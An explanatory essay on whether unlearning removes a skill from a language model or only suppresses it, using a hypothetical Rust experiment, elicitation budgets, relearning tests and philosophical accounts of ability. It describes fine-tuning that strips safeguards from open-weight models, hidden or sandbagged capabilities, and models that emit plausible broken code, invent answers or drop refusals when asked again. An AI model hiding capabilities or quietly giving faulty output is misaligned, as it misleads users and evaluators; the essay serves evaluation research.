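# Incapacity versus unwillingness: when has a skill been removed from a language model?

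## What it means to remove a skill from a language model

A large language model is a program that writes text, including computer code, by predicting one small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in a modern model) that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts these numbers. Most training happens in *pretraining*, when developers run the model over an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. After each batch, a procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the model would have predicted that text better. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. *Fine-tuning* comes afterwards and usually costs far less. Developers train the model further on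 a smaller set of chosen examples to fit it to a task or shape how it answers. Most refusals of dangerous requests come from this stage.

Pretraining on the open web teaches a model things that someone may later want removed, such as private records, copyrighted novels or methods for breaking into computers. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or skills and keeps the rest. A model is not a database, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), and no known procedure identifies the particular weights that hold a particular piece of information, so developers cannot simply delete it. Most unlearning methods for language models therefore use further training. The developer assembles a *forget set* of examples of what the model should lose and a *retain set* of examples of what it should keep,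 then trains the model on both with opposite aims.

The simplest such method, gradient ascent, shows how the two sets work together. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient ascent flips the sign for the forget set, so that each step makes those texts less probable. Left to run alone, this soon wrecks the model's other abilities, and developers therefore add a term that holds performance on the retain set in place:

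total loss = −(loss on the forget set) + λ × (loss on the retain set)

The training procedure minimises the total, and the developer chooses λ to set the retain set's weight. Researchers use several competing standards for what the finished model should resemble, and they also disagree about the aim. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes the effect of training data out of the weights, from *suppression*, which keeps something out of the model's outputs but leaves what it depends on in the weights. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction to classify unlearning methods in *SoK*, a survey of the field, and add that many methods designed for removal may in practice only suppress.

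### Facts and skills

A fact, such as the capital of France, is roughly one association from a country to a city. A *skill* is the ability to carry out a procedure on new cases. A test of whether a child can do long division, for example, should use problems whose answers the child hasn't already seen. Similarly, a model that writes a working program for a problem absent from its training documents is using a skill rather than recalling an answer.

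An evaluator can check whether a model has lost a fact by asking for it in many wordings. Checking whether it has lost a skill requires new problems, because failure on the forget set shows only that those particular items are gone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use the term "derived capability" for competence that a model gains from a set of examples and that reaches beyond them. Their example is a model trained, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the developer later had to make the model unlearn those solutions, a model that refused every question in the collection would pass a test built from it, but might keep all the mathematical ability it had gained.

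A forget set is also hard to draw up for a skill. Bogen and colleagues observe that removal works on discrete pieces of data picked out before training, but not on patterns that a model has put together from many documents, such as the general knowledge of how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Similarly, a forget set for the programming language Rust would surely include Rust source files and tutorials, but it is less clear whether it should include an essay on memory management in C++ that happens to explain the idea on which Rust is built.

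Facts are harder to isolate than the contrast suggests. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a model which no longer recalls a fact directly can often recover it by reasoning over related knowledge, much as someone who has forgotten the name of a capital might work it out from the seat of government. The paper's remedy is to map the supporting facts as a graph and cut the paths that lead back to the target. This is at least conceivable for a fact, because one can list the statements that support it, but it is hard to see what one would list for the ability to debug a program.

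Research on the insides of models tends to point the same way. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) summarises work that ties factual recall to certain word positions in the input and certain ranges of layers in the network, and it aims its own unlearning method at the internal representations that support recall. The paper also notes that dangerous knowledge may be factual or procedural. Yet the WMDP benchmark, a common test of whether such knowledge has been unlearned, consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyber-security. Whether a model answers a question about a software flaw correctly is fairly weak evidence of whether it can exploit one.

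### Three models that score zero on Rust

Writing Rust is a convenient example of a skill because a machine can grade it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, is unusually strict and rejects code that breaks the language's rules on memory. In a hypothetical experiment, three models each attempt 100 Rust problems, and a problem counts as solved if the program compiles and passes its tests. All three models score zero.

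- The *refusing model* learned Rust in pretraining. Its developer then fine-tuned it to decline, and it answers every problem with an apology.
- The *broken-code model* also learned Rust in pretraining. Its developer then fine-tuned it on faulty programs, and it answers with plausible Rust that does not compile.
- The *never-taught model* comes from a developer who took all Rust text out of the data before pretraining. It answers with something closer to C++, which does not compile either.

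The two fine-tuned models correspond to known techniques, training on refusals and training on incorrect answers, both of which Ren and colleagues class as suppression. The never-taught model resembles one in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). That 7-billion-parameter model was trained on only 3% of the usual Rust text, yet it produced code that compiled in 18% of attempts, against 45% for its unfiltered counterpart. The never-taught model's score of exactly zero is therefore an idealisation.

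The three models get the same score. Reading their answers immediately shows which model is refusing, but it helps much less in telling the other two apart, since both write code that fails. Distinguishing those two requires intervening on them and observing what changes.

| Model | After a better prompt | After fine-tuning on fifty worked examples | After long training on Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
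| Refusing | Writes working Rust whenever the prompt gets round the refusal | Back near its old level | At its old level or above |
| Broken-code | Mostly still writes faulty programs, with an occasional success | Much of the way back to its old level | At its old level or above |
| Never-taught | Still fails, except perhaps on easy problems if the prompt includes a language manual | Has picked up some syntax and fails most problems | Writes working Rust, at a cost closer to that of learning the language for the first time |

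The middle column is the most informative. Fifty short programs are enough to signal that training now rewards correct Rust, but far too few to teach the language, with its libraries and its rules about which part of a program owns which piece of memory. If a model goes from zero to competent on fifty examples, nearly all of the competence must have been in the weights beforehand. This inference weakens as models get better, because a model that has mastered twenty other languages may need surprisingly few examples to learn a new one.

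In the last column, all three models write Rust after enough training, as would almost any sufficiently large model, so their final ability barely distinguishes them. They differ in how much training they need.

*Incapacity* means that a model cannot perform a procedure despite strong efforts, of a stated kind and size, to get it to do so. *Unwillingness* means that a model declines or fails to perform a procedure that it is still able to perform, with no motive implied. The never-taught model shows incapacity at any modest level of effort. The other two show unwillingness. One shows it openly through *refusal*, which means stating that it will not or cannot help, while the broken-code model never refuses.

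### Elicitation, its budget and the relearning test

*Elicitation* is any effort to get a model's best performance on a task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools such as a command line, sampling many answers and keeping the best, and software that lets the model revise its work in a loop. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which deals with models that perform below their ability, divides elicitation methods by what they change. Some change only the input, for instance by putting five solved examples in the prompt or writing the first words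 of the model's answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the paper describes it as a strong method that recovers hidden capability from a small number of correct demonstrations.

The result therefore depends on how hard anyone tries to elicit the skill. The *elicitation budget* is the attempts, examples, training tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) and access that an elicitation effort may use. The number of attempts alone can change the result. Suppose a model solves any given Rust problem with probability 0.005 per independent attempt. On a test of 100 problems with one attempt each, it scores zero about 61% of the time, since 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61. Given 1,000 attempts at a single problem, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. This matters in practice for code because the compiler and tests can pick out a working program from the failed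 attempts without human labour.

Saying only that a model cannot write Rust is therefore incomplete. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions", so a claim of incapacity must specify those conditions. A complete claim might be that the model produced no working program in 1,000 attempts per problem, with compiler feedback, after fine-tuning on ten million tokens of Rust. Whether such failure constitutes a lack of ability or is only evidence of it is a question for the philosophy of ability.

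With any generous budget, elicitation shades into teaching. A prompt that contains a Rust manual gives the model that was never taught Rust information it never had. Bogen and colleagues cite the term "ununlearning" for the corresponding effect in unlearned models, where the user's prompt restores the lost knowledge and the model behaves as if it had never lost it. Success after such a prompt shows that the model can use a manual, which may be all that a misuser needs, but it is poor evidence that the weights still contained knowledge of Rust.

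The *relearning test* is the usual way to check whether a skill remains in the weights. An evaluator trains the unlearned model further and measures how fast the removed skill returns. Whether a return after two million tokens is fast or slow depends on the model and the skill, so the test needs a reference. Yoon and colleagues recommend recovery tests that use a model retrained without the forget set as the reference. If the unlearned model regains Rust on a hundredth of the data that the retrained model needs, then something useful for Rust survived the unlearning. A slow return is harder to interpret because it shows only that one training recipe was slow, and different examples or settings might have restored the skill faster.

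### Who needs to know the difference

Someone who reaches the model only through a chat window or a paid API can reword requests and sample repeatedly, as often as the provider allows, but cannot alter the weights or switch off the provider's filters. Suppression may well be enough against such a user. Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a stricter guarantee, grant that withholding answers is often a sufficient goal when the purpose is only to control outputs. The broken-code model might even be the safer of the two suppressed models here, because it has no refusal for a clever prompt to bypass. But it would be a bad product to sell, since a customer with a harmless request is better off with a refusal than with a program full of planted errors. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through their interfaces, which blurs the limits of this category of user. *Open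 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that several studies have got past safeguards that way.

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model. Casper and colleagues describe external filters as trivial for someone with the weights to disable, and they report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove safeguards. Developers also cannot take back a release. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made the model excessively flattering, it restored the earlier version. It cannot do that for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Someone with the weights can get working Rust from either the refusing model or the broken-code model by fine-tuning it on fifty examples. The never-taught model needs more training, but it can learn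 Rust too. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

An evaluator who must certify a model has to decide what resources to assume a misuser has. The AI Security Institute notes that misusers vary in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. In Europe, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly constrains the evaluator's choice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix: companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimises under-elicitation, and matches both the abilities of potential misusers and the expected use of the model. Fine-tuning is among the measures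 it mentions. For open weights, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and holds that a worst-case assessment requires analysing what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. An evaluator to whom the developer grants only a chat window cannot do that analysis. Such an evaluator could probably identify the refusing model with prompts alone, but would have little evidence for distinguishing the broken-code model from the one that never saw Rust.

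## What it takes for a model to have an ability

When a model fails at 1,000 Rust problems, the evaluator knows what it did under those conditions. Saying that it *cannot* write Rust is a claim about what it would do under other conditions, and philosophers disagree about which ones matter. They usually start with the *conditional analysis* of ability. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. A French speaker who sits in silence still has the ability to speak French, because she would if she tried.

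### Trying, failing and being prevented

Two counterexamples to this analysis carry over to language models. In the first, Keith Lehrer imagines being offered a bowl of sweets when he has a pathological aversion to the small red ones. If he chose a red sweet he would take it, so the conditional is true of him. But the aversion stops him from ever choosing a red sweet, and it seems he is unable to take one. A model that refused a task under every possible prompt would be in much the same position. In the second, a good golfer misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she tried, but she surely has the ability to sink such putts. Similarly, one failed program is little evidence that a model can't program.

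A lucky success is weak evidence of an ability too. Anthony Kenny describes a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life and cannot repeat it. On Romy Jaster's "success view", which accounts for both the golfer and the darts player, an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. This view suits the evaluation of models because evaluators can measure proportions, but it leaves open how high the proportion must be and which situations are relevant.

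Which facts are relevant depends on what the speaker holds fixed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thief has taken Jane's bicycle. She can ride given the stable facts about her body, but not given that the bicycle is gone. Philosophers often say that someone like Jane keeps the *general* ability but lacks the *specific* one.

The idea of a *disposition* gives another way to describe a skill that is present but does not show. Fragility is a disposition, and a glass has it even if it never breaks. A crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam would not break if someone struck it, but it is still fragile, and philosophers say that the packing *masks* its fragility. Michael Fara analyses an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries to, so an ability can also be masked without being destroyed. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning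 Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea to content filters, the programs that screen a commercial model's answers. A perfect filter would mask a model's harmful ability without removing it.

Refusal training is a less clear case of masking than packing a fragile glass. Packing doesn't change the glass, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so an evaluator cannot simply remove the mask and check whether the skill is still there. The claim that a fine-tuned model's skill is only masked therefore has to rest on how little it takes to restore the skill.

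The dispositional account is also disputed. Randolph Clarke objects that if something will always block a capacity, and the agent has no say in that, then in an ordinary sense the agent is unable to act. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that such accounts inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Kearl and Wallace suggest that even the best recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and so cannot fully explain ability. Developers need not wait for the dispute to be resolved, but which view is more useful depends on how people access the model. Clarke's view suits someone who can use a model only through a filtered service, for whom a blocked skill may as well be absent. Fara's view is closer to what matters once people can download the weights.

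### What trying could mean for a model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents, and whether a language model is an agent is contentious. Harding and Sharadin avoid the question by replacing the mental notion of trying with one about how the output is best explained. On their account, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions under which, across many instances of the task, its output reliably succeeds when it is best explained as directed at the task. They count as the model only its core function, which takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. Everything else, including the prompt, the sampling method and any filter, is part of the background conditions, and an evaluator may vary all of these to find the model's best performance.

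One way to test whether an output is directed at a task is to make small changes to the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything also gives the correct answer to the original question, but it fails the test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. The evaluator discards the answers that fail and scores only the rest.

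The test works well on the refusing model from the Rust example. Its apology stays the same whatever the problem asks for, so it does not count as an attempt. The evaluator then has nothing to score and has to look for a prompt under which the model does attempt Rust. The test works less well on the broken-code model. Its faulty programs change when the problem changes and stay much the same when the problem is only reworded, so they count as attempts. Since they all fail, an evaluator following the protocol would conclude that the model cannot write Rust under that prompt. The programs might be better described as attempts to write Rust with errors in it, but both descriptions predict the same response to rewording. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that a purely behavioural test cannot separate cases like this, and suggest that evaluators may need to examine the model's internals.

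A model's token probabilities can give partial evidence of an ability that its answers don't show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, its use on a particular occasion. It notes that a base model (one with no fine-tuning) may be unable to answer a psychological test in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative answers. An evaluator could similarly compare the probabilities that the broken-code model assigns to a correct program and to the same program with an error planted in it. If the correct version had the higher probability, that would be good evidence that the model kept the skill. The reverse result would show little, because the fine-tuning trained the model to favor faulty code.

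Harding and Sharadin also use their account to explain refusal training. They discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They argue that, for most capabilities, this training makes the model attempt harmful tasks less often without changing how often its attempts succeed. Their reasons are that it changes the weights little compared with the training before it, that clever prompts get around it, and that further fine-tuning easily undoes it.

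If the method worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to make an attempt, it would recreate Lehrer's aversion. The conditional might still hold, but Harding and Sharadin think it natural to say that the training had removed the ability. They can reach that conclusion by adopting a revision from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, who require that some suitable action be "practically available" to the agent. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin interpret practical availability as the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action.

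The repair has an odd result for unlearning, because a model that refuses a task whatever the prompt would count as having lost the ability even if fine-tuning on fifty worked examples restored it. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so the restored ability would belong to a different model. They do accept success after limited fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original, and they propose measuring how hard the ability is to elicit by the computation that fine-tuning takes. Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants working Rust can use the fine-tuned model whether or not it counts as the same one.

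*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) questions whether a capability has to be something inside the model. The paper argues that talk of capabilities is justified by how it helps people describe, predict and evaluate what models do, and that anyone who ties capabilities to real causal structures in the network needs to give evidence for those structures. If that is right, the claim that a skill has gone from the weights has to be restated as a prediction, such as how much training the model would need before it wrote Rust again. Such predictions would still distinguish the model that refuses to write Rust from the one that was never taught it, but only by degree.

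### Working definitions in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers mostly use rougher definitions. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), which introduced Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing programs, gives one in an appendix on misalignment. It counts a model as capable of a task if the model has "the (possibly latent) capacity to perform task X". Either of two conditions is enough. One is that somebody can make the model perform the task through prompt engineering, fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, "model surgery", or some other technique that draws on latent capabilities rather than adding new ones. The other is that the model can do a different task that it could not do without being able to do this one.

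Chen and colleagues needed a definition of ability because they wanted to show that Codex could write better code than it did. They gave Codex models of different sizes 158 short programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. The models wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Explicitly instructing the models to write correct code helped only a little. Because the same models did better after correct examples, Chen and colleagues concluded that the models were capable of writing the better code.

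Chen and colleagues also considered a rival explanation, that the unusual prompts had disrupted the models and made them truly incapable of writing good code in that setting. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor because the training data, which came from GitHub, contains plenty of poor code. Anyone who tests an unlearned model that writes bad programs must choose between the same explanations, usually with less knowledge of the training data.

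The definition relies on the difference between drawing on latent capabilities and adding new ones, which is the very thing in dispute. Requiring much less data for fine-tuning than for pretraining helps less than it seems to. Ten billion tokens is a thousandth of a ten-trillion-token pretraining set, which surely counts as much less, but ten billion tokens of Rust would fill roughly a hundred thousand books and could teach the language to a model that had never seen it. Meeting either of the definition's conditions is enough to show that a model has a skill, but a model that meets neither may still have it.

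In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define capabilities by how a model responds to prompts. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not. A capability that a model possesses is *hidden* from an auditor who does not know which prompt elicits it. Their experiments use models in which they deliberately hid skills. They note that this definition covers capabilities people could misuse through an API but leaves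 out those that fine-tuning could easily elicit.

These definitions give different verdicts on the three models that score zero on Rust.

| Does the model have the skill? | Refusing model | Broken-code model | Never-taught model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, "exhibits", with an ordinary prompt | No | No | No |
| Greenblatt and colleagues, "possesses" | Yes, because some prompts get round the refusal | Probably not, because the best prompts bring only occasional successes | No |
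| Harding and Sharadin | Yes, for the same reason | Doubtful, because success is unreliable | No, unless a manual in the prompt is allowed |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, because fifty examples restore most of it | Arguable, depending on how much fine-tuning data is "much smaller" |

If a developer retrained the refusing model until it behaved like the broken-code model, the developer could report real progress by the standard of possession but no progress by the standard of Chen and colleagues.

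### Counting attempts

None of these definitions specifies how often a model has to succeed. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds on *p*, the probability that a single sampled answer to a given problem is correct. The paper calls a model incapable of a problem if *p* is below a small threshold ε. It calls the problem feasible if *p* is at least 0.125, an average of one success in eight attempts, and transitional if *p* is between the two thresholds.

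They set ε at about 0.023 because they draw 128 answers to each problem. If all *n* independent attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*. For *n* = 128, that is about 0.023.

For computer code, that threshold is rather high. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.001 on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts, which is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Wang and colleagues' threshold would class the model as incapable of solving this problem, and there is an 88% chance that all 128 of their samples would fail. A user who makes 1,000 attempts will still probably get a working program.

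The user still has to find the working program among the failures. A compiler and tests make that easy, but checking a chemical recipe takes laboratory work, so the user may be able to check only about five attempts.

When a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a checker picks out the success, nearly all of the information in the solution still comes from the model. Selecting one attempt from 1,000 supplies only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a minute probability of writing any program, and they think that almost no claim of ability is true of it. To get one particular 200-token program from that model, with a vocabulary of 100,000, the checker would have to supply about 3,300 bits. Many other programs would also solve the problem, which reduces that number, but it would remain far above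 10.

Wang and colleagues focus mainly on tasks with several steps. If a task takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, its chance of completing the task is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, well below ε. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the model completes the task about 17% of the time, and the task counts as feasible. To test this, they trained models only on single operations in artificial algebra problems, then tested them on problems that chained several operations. Success rates on the chained problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. They conclude that such training creates new capabilities, disagreeing with researchers who think it only elicits latent ones.

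The same arithmetic can mislead an evaluation of unlearning. If a method lowered the success rate of each of the five steps from 0.7 to 0.3, the whole task would move from feasible to incapable, while every step remained comfortably feasible. An evaluator who tested only whole tasks, with 128 attempts at each, would quite likely report that the skill had gone. A misuser with 1,000 attempts would have a 91% chance of completing the task. One who could check each step and retry only the step that failed would need about 17 single-step attempts on average (5 ÷ 0.3).

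These calculations need the success rate on an individual problem. A model that always solves one problem in a thousand and never solves the others also averages 0.1%, but further attempts gain it nothing. Sampling settings matter too, because if the software always takes the most probable token, then 1,000 attempts at one prompt are really the same attempt. Chen and colleagues add a point about estimation. The chance that at least one of *k* answers passes the tests goes by the name *pass@k*, and putting the observed success rate into the formula above underestimates it on average. For *n* sampled answers, of which *c* are correct, they use

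pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With one success in 1,000 samples, this gives exactly 10% for 100 attempts, against 9.5% from the simpler formula. The correction is small here. A sample with no successes gives an estimate of zero by either formula, which is a poor guide to what a larger sample would find.

Showing that a skill is absent takes far more testing than showing that it is present. A handful of working programs, on problems the model cannot have memorised, is good evidence that the skill is present. But suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% confident that a misuser with 1,000 attempts at a problem has at most a 5% chance of solving it. The chance of success per attempt, *p*, must then be below about 0.00005, and the evaluator would have to see about 58,000 attempts fail in a row. With these thresholds,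 the evaluator needs about 58 attempts for each one the misuser can make, however many that is (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95).

Even this covers only one prompt, and a different prompt could have a much higher *p*. Greenblatt and colleagues say it is difficult to show that a model lacks a capability because a hard-to-find prompt might elicit it. Incapacity is therefore a matter of degree, and a claim of incapacity holds only up to the budget somebody has tested.

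### When the prompt teaches the skill

The French-English dictionary is an easy case because it contains the answers, whereas a Rust manual does not contain the program that solves a new problem. If a model that was never taught Rust uses the manual to write that program, it shows a skill, but one it did not have until it processed the prompt.

The accounts of ability disagree about prompts that contain a manual. Greenblatt and colleagues hold that a manual that effectively provides the capability is not a reasonable prompt, so success with it does not show that the model has the skill. Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as one more background condition. They do want to exclude rigged prompts, where a model succeeds by repeating what the user has just told it, and they do so by requiring that the output be directed at the task. This requirement rules out a prompt that contains the finished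 program, but not one that contains the manual. A model that applies the manual's rules to fresh problems passes their test because its programs change with the problem and still work when the prompt is reworded.

Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to reconcile them. A *narrow* ability depends only on how the agent is made, so an exact duplicate would have it too, while a *wide* ability also depends on the agent's surroundings. The model that was never taught Rust but has a manual has a wide ability to write it. Its narrow ability is to learn a programming language from a description, and removing Rust from the weights would not affect that. A developer who claims to have removed a skill from the weights is making a claim about narrow ability, but someone misusing the model needs only the wide ability.

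An evaluator can estimate how much a model learned from a prompt by giving the same prompt to a model that certainly lacks the skill. If both models do equally well with the manual, the unlearned model's success is no sign of leftover knowledge. If the unlearned model can write working Rust from a one-page summary and the comparison model needs the whole manual, the unlearned model's weights probably still held something useful. The evaluator can also ask the unlearned model to write the manual itself, then put that manual in its prompt. Success would count as elicitation even by a strict standard, because no information about Rust came from outside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a retired ski instructor who can no longer get down the slopes but may still know how to ski, and can teach others. An unlearned model that fails to write a program but can accurately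 explain how to write one would be in a similar position, and it could teach another model.

Worked examples in a prompt are harder to classify than manuals. Harding and Sharadin suggest that examples serve, among other things, to get a model to attempt the right task, while prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning raise its chance of success once it does. Their view of examples seems right for Rust, which nobody could learn from five short programs, but it is wrong for a cipher that shifts each letter three places in the alphabet, because one example is nearly enough to teach the cipher and a single sentence states it completely. No developer could make a competent model incapable of that cipher without also damaging its ability to follow instructions. Most skills worth removing are harder to teach in a prompt than the cipher and easier than Rust, so an elicitation budget has to specify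 what reference material the prompt may contain, as well as how many attempts and training tokens are allowed.

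## Four standards that an unlearning claim can be held to

A developer who announces that a model has unlearned Rust could be claiming any of four things:

- *Absence from outputs*: the model no longer produces working Rust when someone asks for it.
- *Open refusal*: the model declines every request for Rust, and goes on declining when the user asks again.
- *Retraining equivalence*: the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without the forget set.
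- *Incapacity under elicitation*: the model fails to write Rust even after an evaluator has spent a stated elicitation budget on it.

Each of these has advocates, and a model can meet one while failing another.

### Absence from outputs

Absence from outputs is the easiest standard to write down. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, give it as a condition on answers. If f₀ is the original model, f′ is the unlearned model and y is the answer that the original model learned for a question x, they require

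f′(x) ≠ y for every x in the forget set

f′(x) = f₀(x) for every other x

An apology satisfies the first line, and so does a wrong answer or a string of random characters.

Li and colleagues study *knowledge editing*, which changes particular associations in a model, usually to correct or update a fact. An edit that can replace one president's name with another can also replace it with "I don't know". They therefore treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is empty, written ∅. They use expressions of ignorance as the empty answer, so a refusal counts as removal under their definition.

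They argue that an unlearned model should behave as the base model does on material it has never seen, and that developers have generally trained chat models to express ignorance of such material. The second premise is doubtful for skills, since a model that never saw Rust will probably write something that looks like C++ when asked for Rust code. Even if both premises were true and a model without the knowledge would refuse, a model that refuses might still have the knowledge, so its refusal would not establish that the knowledge had been removed.

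Li and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn the answers to 40 questions about real-world facts (the forget set). They scored answers by how much of the correct answer's wording they contained. The model scored 0.82 before unlearning. An editing method called AlphaEdit cut the score to 0.08 on the forget set and left it at 0.69 on facts the model was supposed to keep, while gradient ascent cut it to zero on both. AlphaEdit did well by this measure, but Yoon and colleagues point out that a lower score on the forget set isn't always better. A model retrained without the forget set might still give partly correct answers, in which case refusing every question would move the score further from the retrained model's.

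For a skill, the condition f′(x) ≠ y is far too weak. A request for a sorting function has a huge number of correct answers, so a model could satisfy the condition by renaming one variable in the reference program. An evaluator has to replace the single answer with a test of whether the program works:

P(the output passes the tests | x) ≤ c for every prompt x in a stated set

Here c is a ceiling that the evaluator chooses. The refusing model, the broken-code model and the never-taught model from the Rust example would all meet this standard on ordinary prompts. The standard is practical because the evaluator can test it in an afternoon without the training data or the weights.

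### Open refusal

The broken-code model stays within the ceiling on working programs, but it misleads anyone who trusts its code. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, regard this kind of behaviour as a failure of unlearning. Their example is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of cardiovascular risks. After unlearning, one model invented a description of the drug, and another produced repetitive nonsense. A patient would be better off with a plain statement that the model cannot answer.

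Gu and colleagues define *honest unlearning* in two parts. On the retain set, the model must keep its abilities and its honesty. On the forget set, it must really have lost the target knowledge and must consistently acknowledge the loss. An answer about forgotten material counts as dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the material, invents a substitute, or abandons an earlier refusal when the user rewords the question or gently asks again.

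They measure consistency by asking twice. The *rejection rate* is the share of forget-set questions that the model declines or answers with a statement of uncertainty. For the questions it declined, they ask a follow-up and calculate

rejection rate after two rounds = rejection rate × (number declined both times ÷ number declined the first time)

Gu and colleagues' results on biology questions from WMDP show why the follow-up matters. They started from a model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes a model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction. This model declined 1.4% of the questions, compared with 1.9% for the original, so removing the knowledge did not make the model more likely to say that it didn't know. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers raised the rejection rate to 63%, but the model still refused only 26% of the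 questions after the second round. Their own method, ReVa, targets the activations that accompany a refusal rather than its wording, and it reached 61% in the first round and 45% after the second. When they applied ReVa after a different unlearning method, BLUR, the rates were 64% and 63%.

Multiple-choice questions were more misleading. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, and models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods often chose it. But the same models chose the fifth option about as often when it read "I like the weather in California", so their choice of "I don't know" had mostly reflected a preference for the last option. When the researchers shuffled the options, one such model picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

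Refusal is also poor evidence that knowledge is gone. One model that Gu and colleagues fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" declined many open-ended questions but still answered multiple-choice questions on the same material with high accuracy. They call this "masked knowledge", and their definition therefore requires forgetting as well as refusal. But they judge forgetting mainly by whether multiple-choice accuracy falls to the 25% expected from guessing, and they did not study relearning attacks in depth. A model could therefore pass their tests and still regain the knowledge after a little fine-tuning.

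If a model can still write Rust, it can truthfully say "I won't write Rust" but not "I don't know Rust." A developer who wants honest refusals therefore needs a separate test of whether the skill is still there to know which sentence to train. This makes open refusal hard to use as a definition of removal, although it is a sensible additional requirement for a product.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to combine refusal with removal. They object that deletion methods suppress particular sequences of tokens, which may leave the underlying knowledge intact or damage its neighbours, and that refusal methods leave the knowledge where it was. Their proposal uses a quantity called *free energy*, which they calculate from the raw score z that the model gives each token v in its vocabulary:

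E = −T × log Σ exp(z(v) / T)

T is a constant. Yang and colleagues take low energy to mean that the model has a confident answer and high energy to mean that it has none. They train the model to have high energy on the forget set and low energy elsewhere, and make the system refuse whenever the energy exceeds a threshold.

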